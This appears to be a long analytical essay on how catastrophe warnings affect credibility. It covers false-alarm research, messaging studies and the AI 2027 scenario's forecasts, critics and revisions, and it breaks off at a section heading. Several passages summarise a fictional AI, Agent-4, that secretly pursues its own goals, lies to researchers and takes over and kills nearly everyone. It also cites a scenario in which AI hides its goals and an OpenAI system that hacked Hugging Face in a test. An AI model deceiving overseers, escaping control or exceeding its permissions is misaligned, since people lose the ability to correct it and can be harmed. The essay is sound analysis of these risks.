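A warning that doesn't come true is some evidence against the person who gave it, and the more confident she was, the stronger that evidence is. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally. One thinks a catastrophe by 2030 is likely, and the other gives it a 1% chance. If no catastrophe happens by then, the reader should trust the first forecaster less than the second, and can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much less.

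| Alarmed forecaster's stated chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Reader's credence in her after a quiet 2030 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 20% | 45% |
| 5% | 49% |

Her credibility should barely suffer if she said 20%. But "12 years left" gives no probability and sounds close to certain, so listeners who hear only that phrase will judge her by the top row, even if her private estimate was nearer the third.

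Audiences penalise forecasters more than Bayes' theorem justifies, and their reaction depends partly on how the forecast was worded. Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2019), in *When unlikely outcomes occur*, studied how people judge forecasters who called an outcome unlikely before it happened. If "unlikely" means a 20% chance, such outcomes should happen about one time in five, but people may still think the forecast was wrong. Forecasters kept more credibility if they had given a number instead of the word. The experiment tested the opposite of a false alarm, so it only indirectly supports putting numbers on warnings of catastrophe.

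David Rode and Paul Fischbeck collected forecasts of climate apocalypse, 79 of them since 1970 according to Carnegie Mellon, Fischbeck's university. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed. In *Apocalypse now?* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021), they point out that people can observe the outcome of such forecasts only when they fail. They found that forecasts which mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online, and that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other forecasters did. The forecasts that spread furthest therefore tended to be the ones that would lose the most credibility if they failed. Rode and Fischbeck also argue that scientists damage their credibility by trying to appear unanimous. But online presence measures attention, and is weak evidence of how much trust people lose when a forecast fails.

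The best experiments on scientists' wrong predictions come from the pandemic. In *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, Wingen, Posten and Dohle (2025) showed people in Germany ten real statements about Covid-19 by well-known scientists and revealed whether each had turned out to be correct. One group's set had eight correct statements and the other's had two, but both sets came from the same scientists. In the first of three experiments, with 1,707 people, average trust in scientists was 5.0 out of 7 in the group shown eight correct statements and 4.3 in the group shown two. The gap was about as large in the second experiment and slightly larger in the third.

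This loss of trust had no clear effect on whether people intended to take precautions. Across 3,761 people, both groups were about equally willing to keep their distance, wash their hands, wear masks and get vaccinated. In the first experiment, the group that saw mostly wrong statements was slightly more willing to get vaccinated, but this did not recur in the next experiment. Yet among people who saw no statements, those who trusted scientists more were much more willing to take precautions. Trust and caution may therefore have a common cause, such as a person's politics or upbringing, which a short text does not change.

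These experiments don't prove that false alarms destroy trust, because the team did not report how either group compared with people who had seen no statements. The gap between the groups could have come from accurate statements raising trust, wrong ones lowering it, or both. Some of the wrong statements were also reassuring, and the team asked its questions within minutes of showing the statements.

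Tornado warnings provide some real-world evidence about the effects of false alarms, because forecasters issue many warnings and most are false. In 2009, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American regions and found that expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. That suggests people stop taking shelter. But people may hear several tornado warnings a year and see that nothing happens, whereas they get no such regular feedback on warnings about the climate in 2100 or about AI that doesn't yet exist.

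Committed believers may hardly react to a failed forecast. The critic Frank Kermode, quoted in the Breakthrough Institute's *After Revelatory Environmentalism*, observed that apocalypse "can be disconfirmed without being discredited". If so, a missed date would do a movement little harm among its supporters and more among undecided people. None of the experiments above tested that, or what happens when a scientist predicts a catastrophe and it fails to arrive. Most claims about how climate alarm damages credibility, including claims about the damage from RCP8.5 once politicians took it up, are therefore informed guesswork.

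### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

At The New York Times's DealBook Summit in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose told a panel that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to discount their predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". Sarah Guo, a venture capitalist on the panel, said people had once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world.

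Guo's history is doubtful. Victorian doctors did worry that the speed and jolting of trains could drive passengers insane, and New Yorkers in the 1880s feared overhead wires, which had killed several people. These were fears of local harm, and some were justified. A closer match is the fear among a few members of the public that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists investigated and told people there was no danger. AI researchers have given no such reassurance, and their median answer in the 2023 survey was a 5% chance of catastrophe.

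Roose's charge is more serious, because advocates do warn of catastrophe and new models keep coming out. The advocates usually reply that hardly anyone called the existing models catastrophic. The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model. That May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI but set no date. People still cite OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019 as a false alarm, but OpenAI was worried about fake news and similar misuse.

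The reply is largely correct about what the best-known advocates predicted, but less convincing about what they asked for. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict rules for a class of models that included some already available to the public, and wanted developers to pause or withdraw any they could not show to be trustworthy. People can call for regulation without predicting disaster, but those who hear that a model needs emergency controls, and then use it for a year to write emails, may reasonably conclude that somebody exaggerated. Some small protest groups have also made much wilder claims.

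Advocates who give a date risk being wrong, but leaving it out can make their warnings seem unfalsifiable. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so critics can't call his forecast a failure until 2043. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, has repeatedly refused to give a date. The AI Futures Project risked being wrong by putting a year in the title of *AI 2027*. *Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that arguments over the date of AGI may be creating another misleading deadline, since there may be no single day on which AI becomes dangerous.

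A disaster can also fail to happen because people took the warning seriously. Programmers spent years correcting software that stored the year as two digits, and as a result little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Many people now remember the millennium bug as a panic. If governments regulate AI strictly and no catastrophe follows, people could remember the warnings about AI the same way. Those who called for the rules could protect themselves by saying in advance that their forecast assumes no strict regulation, though critics could still say that nothing would have happened anyway. Warnings about the millennium bug are easier to defend, because programmers could show which faults they had found and fixed.

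A partial confirmation may not restore trust either. After an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, many people called the incident a warning shot. According to the same essay, others soon replied that it had been a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off, and news coverage moved to other subjects. The campaigner had seen this before with hurricanes and floods, which shocked people but didn't lead to policies anywhere near the scale of the problem.

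### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some critics object to warnings of AI catastrophe even if the warnings might be true. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". These critics argue that attention is limited, and that every headline about extinction takes some of it away from biased algorithms, deepfakes and job losses. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates such risks, quotes the *Nature* line and disputes it.

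*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments on 10,800 people, mostly in the United States. Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Every group still thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

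One result suggested that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The same people also rated immediate harms as slightly more likely. Neither result reappeared in the larger third experiment.

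The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people stop caring about present harms. But much of the complaint is about the attention of policymakers and funders. A minister can take up only so many bills and a foundation can fund only so many projects, so extinction could crowd out other subjects even if the public cares about both. Checking whether this happens would require records of budgets, hearings and grants. Concern about extinction may also bring new money into AI policy, some of which goes to present harms.

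### Extinction, jobs or children

Campaigners disagree about how much to alarm the public. In 2023 the writer Erik Hoel advised AI safety advocates to copy the "panic, lobbying, and outrage" that had worked for climate activists. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes him alongside people who fear what such tactics would lead to. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who once worked on environmental policy, wants a broad public campaign but says it must at all costs avoid the partisan divide that formed over climate change in the United States.

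Others want to keep campaigning about AI but focus on harms other than catastrophe. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI, drawn from 18 messages on six themes, and asked which would be most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Jobs scored highest, children also did well, and existential risk came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

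The team's members work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank CFG. They accept that AI could cause human extinction and want to mobilise the public to demand regulation, so they have no obvious bias against extinction warnings. But they were looking for a message that works, and their survey could only rank the ones they had written. It can't show that the extinction messages would have moved nobody, or that anyone who preferred the message about jobs would have signed a petition. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message could pull down its score, as happened with mental health.

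Their explanation is weaker than their ranking. They attribute the poor result partly to terror management theory, according to which people reminded of death defend their existing beliefs and push the reminder away. In 2022, 21 laboratories tried to reproduce one of the theory's classic findings and found little or no effect. A simpler explanation is that people have seen colleagues lose jobs and have children to look after, while extinction by AI is hard to imagine and nobody had told them what a petition could do about it. This would also fit the finding in health research that fear works better when people know how to respond.

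Campaigning on jobs and children has a drawback that the survey did not measure. A law that keeps chatbots from befriending children may be good, but it would do nothing to stop a company from losing control of a superintelligent system. Trippenbach and colleagues expect everyday concerns to make AI a bigger political issue, which would then create demand for wider controls. That might happen, but politicians might instead pass the chatbot law and consider the matter closed. People who joined to protect their jobs could also feel misled if they learned that the organisers' main concern had always been extinction.

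An hour of argument may change an audience's views more than a single sentence does. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. The event consisted of a 13-minute talk, a 35-minute conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of surveys taken before and after it. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both times. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

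Most people gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 who considered themselves experts, none raised it and 2 lowered it. The experts may have already heard the arguments, or they may have been better at spotting weak ones, but too few of them changed their estimates to tell which.

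The study had no control group, and one of its two authors gave the talk. The subjects had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have raised their estimates because they sensed what the speaker hoped to hear. Kestin and Soares acknowledge both the self-selection and the possible pressure to give higher estimates. The survey also had no question about whether people would do anything differently.

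The figure most likely to be quoted is the median after the event, which the abstract gives as 70%. This is the midpoint of the answer "60–80%", and the question was conditional on AI companies proceeding "largely unimpeded by external intervention". A headline saying that a Harvard audience expects a 70% chance of catastrophe would leave out that condition, and that the same people had already put the chance at around 50% before Soares spoke.

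## AI 2027 and the year in its title

*AI 2027* has a year in its title and human extinction in one of its endings, and many readers thought the authors were sure of 2027. The authors considered it the single most likely year for AGI to arrive, but thought AGI was more likely to arrive after 2027 than by the end of it. In January 2026, newspapers reported that the authors had moved their forecast of the disaster to a later date. By November, the authors again expected the decisive step in 2027.

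### The story and its two endings

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster. In early 2027, China steals one of OpenBrain's models. By September, the newest model, Agent-4, produces a year of algorithmic progress every week, but it is misaligned and intends to build a successor that serves Agent-4's goals. Researchers find circumstantial evidence of this, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times. A committee of executives and officials must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

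In the "race" ending, the company carries on. Agent-4 designs a superintelligent successor, and politicians and generals come to depend on its advice. In 2028 robots start building factories that make more robots. In 2029 the United States and China sign a peace deal that their AIs devised to benefit the AIs themselves, and in mid-2030 the resulting AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers catch Agent-4 in contradictory lies, shut it down and train models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, though a small group of executives and officials ends up with enormous power.

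Much of the later confusion about the forecasts came from mixing up five milestones. The AI Futures Project dated three of them in the scenario and defined the other two later.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | – |
| Superhuman coder | The job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
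| Superhuman AI Researcher | The same for all the intellectual work in AI research | August 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually all intellectual tasks, at least as well as top experts | – |
| Superintelligence | Every intellectual task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

When the team gives a date for AGI, it means TED-AI.

### Why 2027, and why a second ending

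Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained the choice of year in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview published in August 2026 but evidently recorded some months earlier. The year came from Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author. In early 2024, when the team began the first draft, his median for AGI was 2027, the year by which he gave it a 50% chance of arriving. He thought AI was already good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that developers had hardly begun to train it on those. He also couldn't find a benchmark that would still challenge AI after 2027 if trends continued.

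Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 by the time AI 2027 came out, and Lifland's was 2031. Moving the events by a year or two would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the team mostly left the dates alone. They could still defend 2027, because all of them saw it as the most likely year or close to it, but the title partly reflects when they started writing.

Lifland said the team considered the race ending more likely, but wrote the slowdown ending to work out what success would look like and to avoid seeming more certain than they were. They tried for a while to write a happy ending in which humanity had plenty of time to make AI safe, but couldn't make the politics believable. In the published version, a delay of a few months is just enough. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an otherwise admiring review, called only the race ending realistic and said the other relied on "wildly optimistic miracles".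 Lifland largely agrees that the slowdown ending needs luck. Unlike the race ending, it describes how people would most probably stay in control if they did.

AI 2027 was meant to follow its authors' best guess on the most important points, such as when AI overtakes people, whether it is misaligned and how far governments get involved. The authors also had to fill in details that they knew were unlikely. For example, Lifland recalls that they gave the specific goals of Agent-4 in the story a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. Most readers probably remember best that the AI kills everyone. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would do this after taking over at less than 50%, and says many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story.

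Choosing the most likely event at every step would also have produced a poor forecast. Lifland imagines a 3% chance each month of something extraordinary happening. A writer who always chose the likelier option would describe three years without an extraordinary event, although the chance of at least one in that time is about 67%. Lifland suspects AI 2027 should have included more wild events, but each one would have given critics another implausible detail to attack.

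### The most likely year and the median year

The modal year is the single most likely one, and the median year is the one by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. They can be several years apart. The forecaster and her numbers in the following example are invented.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that AGI has arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1% | 1% |
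| 2026 | 8% | 9% |
| 2027 | 15% | 24% |
| 2028 | 12% | 36% |
| 2029 | 9% | 45% |
| 2030 | 7% | 52% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 72% |
| 2036–2045 | 14% | 86% |
| Later or never | 14% | 100% |

Her modal year is 2027, but she gives it only a 15% chance, and her median is in 2030. If she told a reporter "2027" one year and "2030" the next, he could announce a three-year delay even though her forecast had not changed. A small revision can also change the mode. If she moved two percentage points from 2027 to 2028, her most likely year would change but her median would not.

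Forecasts of AGI tend to have a long tail of late dates because AGI can't arrive earlier than today but could arrive very late. Lifland expects progress to slow if AGI has not arrived by the early 2030s, because companies will be unable to keep multiplying their spending on computers and researchers. That slowdown would spread the remaining probability over many years.

Long tails also make it risky to estimate the time between two milestones by subtracting one median from another. Lifland's median dates for the Automated Coder and TED-AI were about three years apart, yet his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. Suppose two consecutive stages of progress each take 1, 2 or 9 years, with equal chances. The median for each stage is 2 years, but the median for both together is 10, because more than half of the combinations include at least one 9. Someone who subtracted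 2 from 10 would wrongly conclude that the second stage usually takes 8 years.

### What each added detail costs

A story cannot be more likely than its least likely part, and every detail that could turn out otherwise makes it even less likely. The next table lists the main events of the race ending in order. The 15% is the invented forecaster's figure for 2027. The other percentages are also invented, though the fifth is consistent with what Lifland says about extinction.

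| Claim | Chance if the earlier claims are true | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives in 2027 | 15% | 15% |
| It is misaligned | 60% | 9% |
| The company sees warning signs but continues | 50% | 4.5% |
| The AI takes control | 60% | 2.7% |
| It kills nearly everyone | 45% | 1.2% |
| It does so in 2030, with biological weapons | 10% | 0.1% |

A critic could fairly say that this story has about one chance in a thousand of coming true. The chance that AI takes control at all is much higher, about 15%, if AGI can arrive at any time up to 2045 (which the same forecaster considers 86% likely) and the next three percentages stay the same. Most of those takeovers would happen in years and ways that the story doesn't describe.

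Readers often judge a detailed scenario more likely than a vaguer one, because detail makes a story easier to believe. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and another group for the probability of both a break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave a higher probability, although two events together cannot be more likely than one of them alone.

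"AI 2027" deliberately includes details that make the scenario as a whole less likely, because vague claims are hard to check and because writing out the details revealed questions that had been missed. This tradeoff makes sense if readers grade the scenario one prediction at a time, but not if they ask whether all of it came true, since the answer was always going to be no.

### Three kinds of criticism

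In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind the scenario. The model started from the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. It gave about equal weight to this length doubling at a steady rate and to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. Under the second assumption, all future doublings take no more than ten times as long as the first one, so AI reaches tasks of unlimited length by a fixed date. The table shows the effect if the first doubling takes five months.

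| Doublings still needed | Time if each takes 5 months | Time if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| 20 | 100 months | 44 months |
| 30 | 150 months | 48 months |

On the accelerating curve, needing 30 doublings instead of 20 adds only four months, even though ten doublings make a task about a thousand times longer. As titotal pointed out, the model could therefore predict superhuman coders within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start. He also found that the curve fitted the past record badly, and thought the authors had given people too much confidence in a crude model.

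Lifland accepted some technical points and corrected the model, but he told AXRP that he rejected nearly all of titotal's arguments against this kind of forecasting. He defends the accelerating curve by arguing that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of every length, so the measure has to become infinite at some point. He may be right, but the argument doesn't establish when that will happen. Lifland calls setting the curve's shape perhaps the method's biggest limitation, and admits that his belief in the acceleration hardly depends on past data. This supports titotal's complaint, because it means that past data provide little evidence for the acceleration.

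By August 2026 the team had lost faith in the method too. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it had "huge weaknesses", and they gave most weight to a different method. Yet the two versions of the original model had put the median date for a superhuman coder in 2027 and 2028. Those dates now look better than the later ones that replaced them, though nobody had much reason to trust the model at the time.

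Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that language models are too unreliable to lead to AGI, was more dismissive. The Guardian quoted him calling the scenario a "work of fiction" and some of its conclusions "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". AI 2027 contains dozens of checkable predictions about 2025 and 2026, and real progress has been closer to them than his description would suggest, although the scenario is a story and almost all of its details will be wrong. The takeover comes later in the story, so the accuracy of these early predictions is little evidence of whether that part is fantasy.

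The third criticism came from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In "AI as Normal Technology", published in the same month as *AI 2027*, they argued that AI would change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because companies and institutions adopt new tools slowly. In November 2025 the two sides published a list of shared views in the magazine *Asterisk*. Both expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet, and to master most existing benchmarks soon while still failing at some mundane tasks. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it came soon. They also wanted companies to disclose more, governments to build up their own expertise, and nobody to put AI in charge of critical systems.

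One side still expected AGI within a few years, and the other expected decades of gradual change. But both supported requiring disclosure, so a minister could require it without first settling that disagreement.

### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the history of the authors' median forecasts for when AGI will arrive, which have often moved both earlier and later.

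| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 (first draft) | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 partly because of corrections to the model and partly because of evidence that AI tools were slowing programmers down. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a new version released at the end of that year, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point.

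Journalists noticed the new model in January 2026. "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity" was the Guardian's headline, and the Independent, the Washington Post, Inc and the Daily Mirror also covered the change. They were right that the forecasts had moved later. But the AI Futures Project listed three errors in the coverage:

- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident of a milestone in 2027.
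- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old modal year with the new model's output for typical settings. The Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians.
- The same four treated the dates shown on the model's website as Kokotajlo's, when they came from Lifland's settings.

The second error matters most. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later by about two and a half years, but counting from the modal year of 2027 makes the shift look like almost four. Lifland's settings gave later dates, so using them made the change look even larger. The team conceded that the comparison was tricky because it had not reported its old medians or its new modal year "very prominently". It had already added a note about modes and medians to the scenario's introduction in November 2025, seven months after publication. After the articles appeared, it changed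 the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first.

The forecasts soon moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier. METR's newer measurements had shown that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was doubling faster, about every four months by Kokotajlo's estimate instead of every five and a half. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, Kokotajlo also lowered the task length he thought full automation would require from three years of human work to one. That change was a matter of judgement, and at four months per doubling it would by itself move his forecast about six months earlier.

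In August Lifland and colleagues added a method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assume that the part of this factor above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had already doubled programmers' speed, that full automation would correspond to a factor of 20, and that the excess over 1 would double every five months. The excess would then grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts full automation in about May 2028. But the present uplift is very uncertain. A METR study had found a speed-up of only 4% to 20%, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's employees reported a factor of 4. If Kokotajlo's other estimates stay the same, a present speed-up of 10% gives October 2029 and a factor of 4 gives September 2027.

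### Grading the scenario

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared AI 2027 with events and calculated that the measurable quantities had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, averaged across categories of prediction. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, which they thought a worse guide. In August, with more data, the team put the pace at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them.

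In AI 2027, OpenBrain automates its coding in January 2027, 21 months after the scenario's publication. At 75% of that pace, this would take 28 months and happen in August 2027. This estimate assumes that the ratio stays the same, although events in the scenario speed up sharply in 2027.

An average also hides which predictions did badly. In February, the team estimated that AI was speeding up AI research by only 17% as much as the scenario had predicted, and the rest of the plot depends on this speedup. In August, the team thought its chapter on coding automation in early 2026 had been accurate. The next chapter, in which China's government starts merging the country's AI companies in mid-2026, looked more like a miss.

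Most other forecasters had instead underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. For the most part, only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and only slightly. *AI 2027* had therefore done fairly well by being 10% to 30% too fast, although its hardest predictions had yet to be tested.

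### The return to 2027

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this measure five months ahead of the scenario. The 70% to 90% figure from August was for a different measure, so the two results don't contradict each other. But three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one.

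In the November update, every author now thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. A 50% chance would put the median at the end of 2027, so their AGI forecasts had returned to about the year in the title, ten months after newspapers reported a delay. METR's estimate cast doubt on the assumption behind that delay, which was that AI would do rather little to speed up research before it could automate coding.

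The new forecast also has weaknesses. Its most important evidence, METR's estimate, concerned one company and was very uncertain. Anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace would have been unsurprising. The authors wrote quickly and warned of possible errors. One of their methods kept only the runs of the old model that matched METR's result, which gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. But they had not established why the old model had been so wrong, so its predictions remain doubtful. Simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, support the general conclusion better.

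Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI research is accelerating but argues that AI may need data from outside AI research, such as from medicine or management, to become as good as top experts in every field, and that this data could take a long time to collect. METR's estimate gives no reason to stop expecting this obstacle to someone who expected it before November. This is a strong objection to the TED-AI forecast but a much weaker one to the Superhuman AI Researcher forecast. Tadepalli also sums up the 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI as "they predict superintelligence in 2027", which makes a roughly even chance sound like an expectation and replaces TED-AI with a higher milestone.

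Others also revised their views. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of reactions to METR's report, describes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing a risk of AI takeover within a year and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as expecting superintelligence by 2030. It also covers many sceptics. All of them were reacting to the same report, so agreement among them adds little independent evidence.

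### A high-end case and a most likely year

Readers misread *AI 2027* and RCP8.5 in different ways. Many people took RCP8.5, a high-end case, for the expected future, and needed to hear that lower emissions were more likely. The year 2027 was close to the one its authors thought most likely, but many readers of *AI 2027* took it for a certainty. They needed to hear that the date was a reasonable choice but that any single year, including 2027, was improbable.

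The title of *AI 2027* leaves out the scenario's main caveat, whereas RCP8.5 lost its caveats over several years as the data passed from one discipline to the next. The introduction to the scenario's printable version says only that it is "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade, but a title can't convey a probability distribution. Lifland told AXRP that the name helped draw more attention to the date than the team had anticipated. Some readers fixed on 2027 exactly, and others were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median. He still thought many people had moved in the right direction by taking seriously that AGI could come soon.

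The team published a note on modes and medians within seven months to correct the misreading, while the IPCC took eleven years to reject "business as usual" as a label for RCP8.5. But the note couldn't reach people who had only heard the title, and several large newspapers still repeated the misreading two months later.

### "As fast as is technically feasible"

Since August 2026 the team's forecasts have described what will happen if AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, for example without governments stepping in to slow it down. Lifland and colleagues admit that the team had not been clear about this before. Its supporting documents implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, while some authors assumed there would be none. Part of any difference between the forecasts before and after August could therefore come from the change in what was being forecast.

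The condition works much like a no-policy baseline in climate research. It separates what the technology allows from what people decide to do about it, so a government can see what it would be choosing if it did nothing. It is also similarly vague. Taken literally, it is never met, because no company works as fast as is technically feasible, and it is unclear whether a war over Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, would break it. The November wording, "no substantial deliberate slowdown", is clearer, because a delay caused by a war or a recession would count against the forecast, but one caused by a treaty would not.

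As with p(doom), leaving out the policy assumption can change what a number means. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is as likely as not. Her overall probability is 35%, so a journalist who reports the 60% without its condition wrongly implies that she thinks arrival by then is more likely than not.

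This is already happening in headlines. According to the headline of *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), an article on the American defence news site Defense One, experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". The words "may" and "as soon as" properly express uncertainty about the date, but the headline omits that the date could depend on what governments and companies do.

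The November forecasters consider that dependence the main point. They published in a hurry because they wanted companies to pause or substantially slow development of the most advanced AI, followed by an international agreement. If the forecasters succeed, the condition will not hold, and 2027 could end without a Superhuman AI Researcher even if they were right about the technology.

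## Sets of several AI scenarios

A planner who prepares only for the events in *AI 2027* has tested their plans against a single bad future. Several organisations have therefore published a range of AI futures, and the AI Futures Project has since written about other dates and policies. The CMIP7 scenarios give climate researchers common numbers to run through their own models, but AI research groups still lack an equivalent.

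### Five attempts at a range

In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations published *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*. The study has five scenarios with two endings each, according to the centre's *The future of AI*. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI rapidly speeds up its own development and whether one actor or several lead.

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote four scenarios for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. In these scenarios, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Each has two variants, such as AI that does professional work on a computer but does physical tasks poorly. According to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, the paper also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the two documents are not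 independent views of the future.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, scores five futures from 1 to 5 on capability, access, security, adoption, job displacement and international cooperation. In the most dangerous one, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks from 2029, hides its goals and has significant control over critical systems.

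The AI Futures Project's team instead wrote further stories. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, posted *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025) after three Sundays of work. In it, AI becomes a superhuman coder in 2032, and the story then splits into a fast branch and a slow one. In July 2026 the team published *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team calls this "a recommendation, not a prediction" and compares it with several other policies.

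| Set | What separates the scenarios | Probabilities | Assumed policy | Reviewers | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | Speed of progress; number of leaders | None | Varies by scenario | 20 experts without direct industry ties | Covers events to April 2025; no replacement date |
| Dean | Speed of progress after 2032 | None for the branches | Varies by branch | Comments from Kokotajlo | One-off |
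| Hobbs and colleagues | What AI can do in 2030 | None | Not specified | Named experts and national delegations | Covers events to October 2025; no replacement date |
| Government Office for Science | Six uncertainties | None | No British intervention | Expert workshops and peer review | Replaced a 2023 set; no date for the next |
| *AI 2040* | American policy from 2029 | Yes, for most plans | Varies by plan | A part-time consultant, then public critics | Log of corrections; no replacement date |

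The people behind these sets overlap. Hobbs and Docherty gave CFG feedback on its scenarios, as did Kokotajlo and Lifland, and CFG took some of its upper limits for computing power from *AI 2027*. Britain's AI Security Institute helped with the government's set, and one of its staff advised the OECD team. So if similar futures appear in several sets, that is rather weak evidence that they are plausible.

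### How the authors chose their futures

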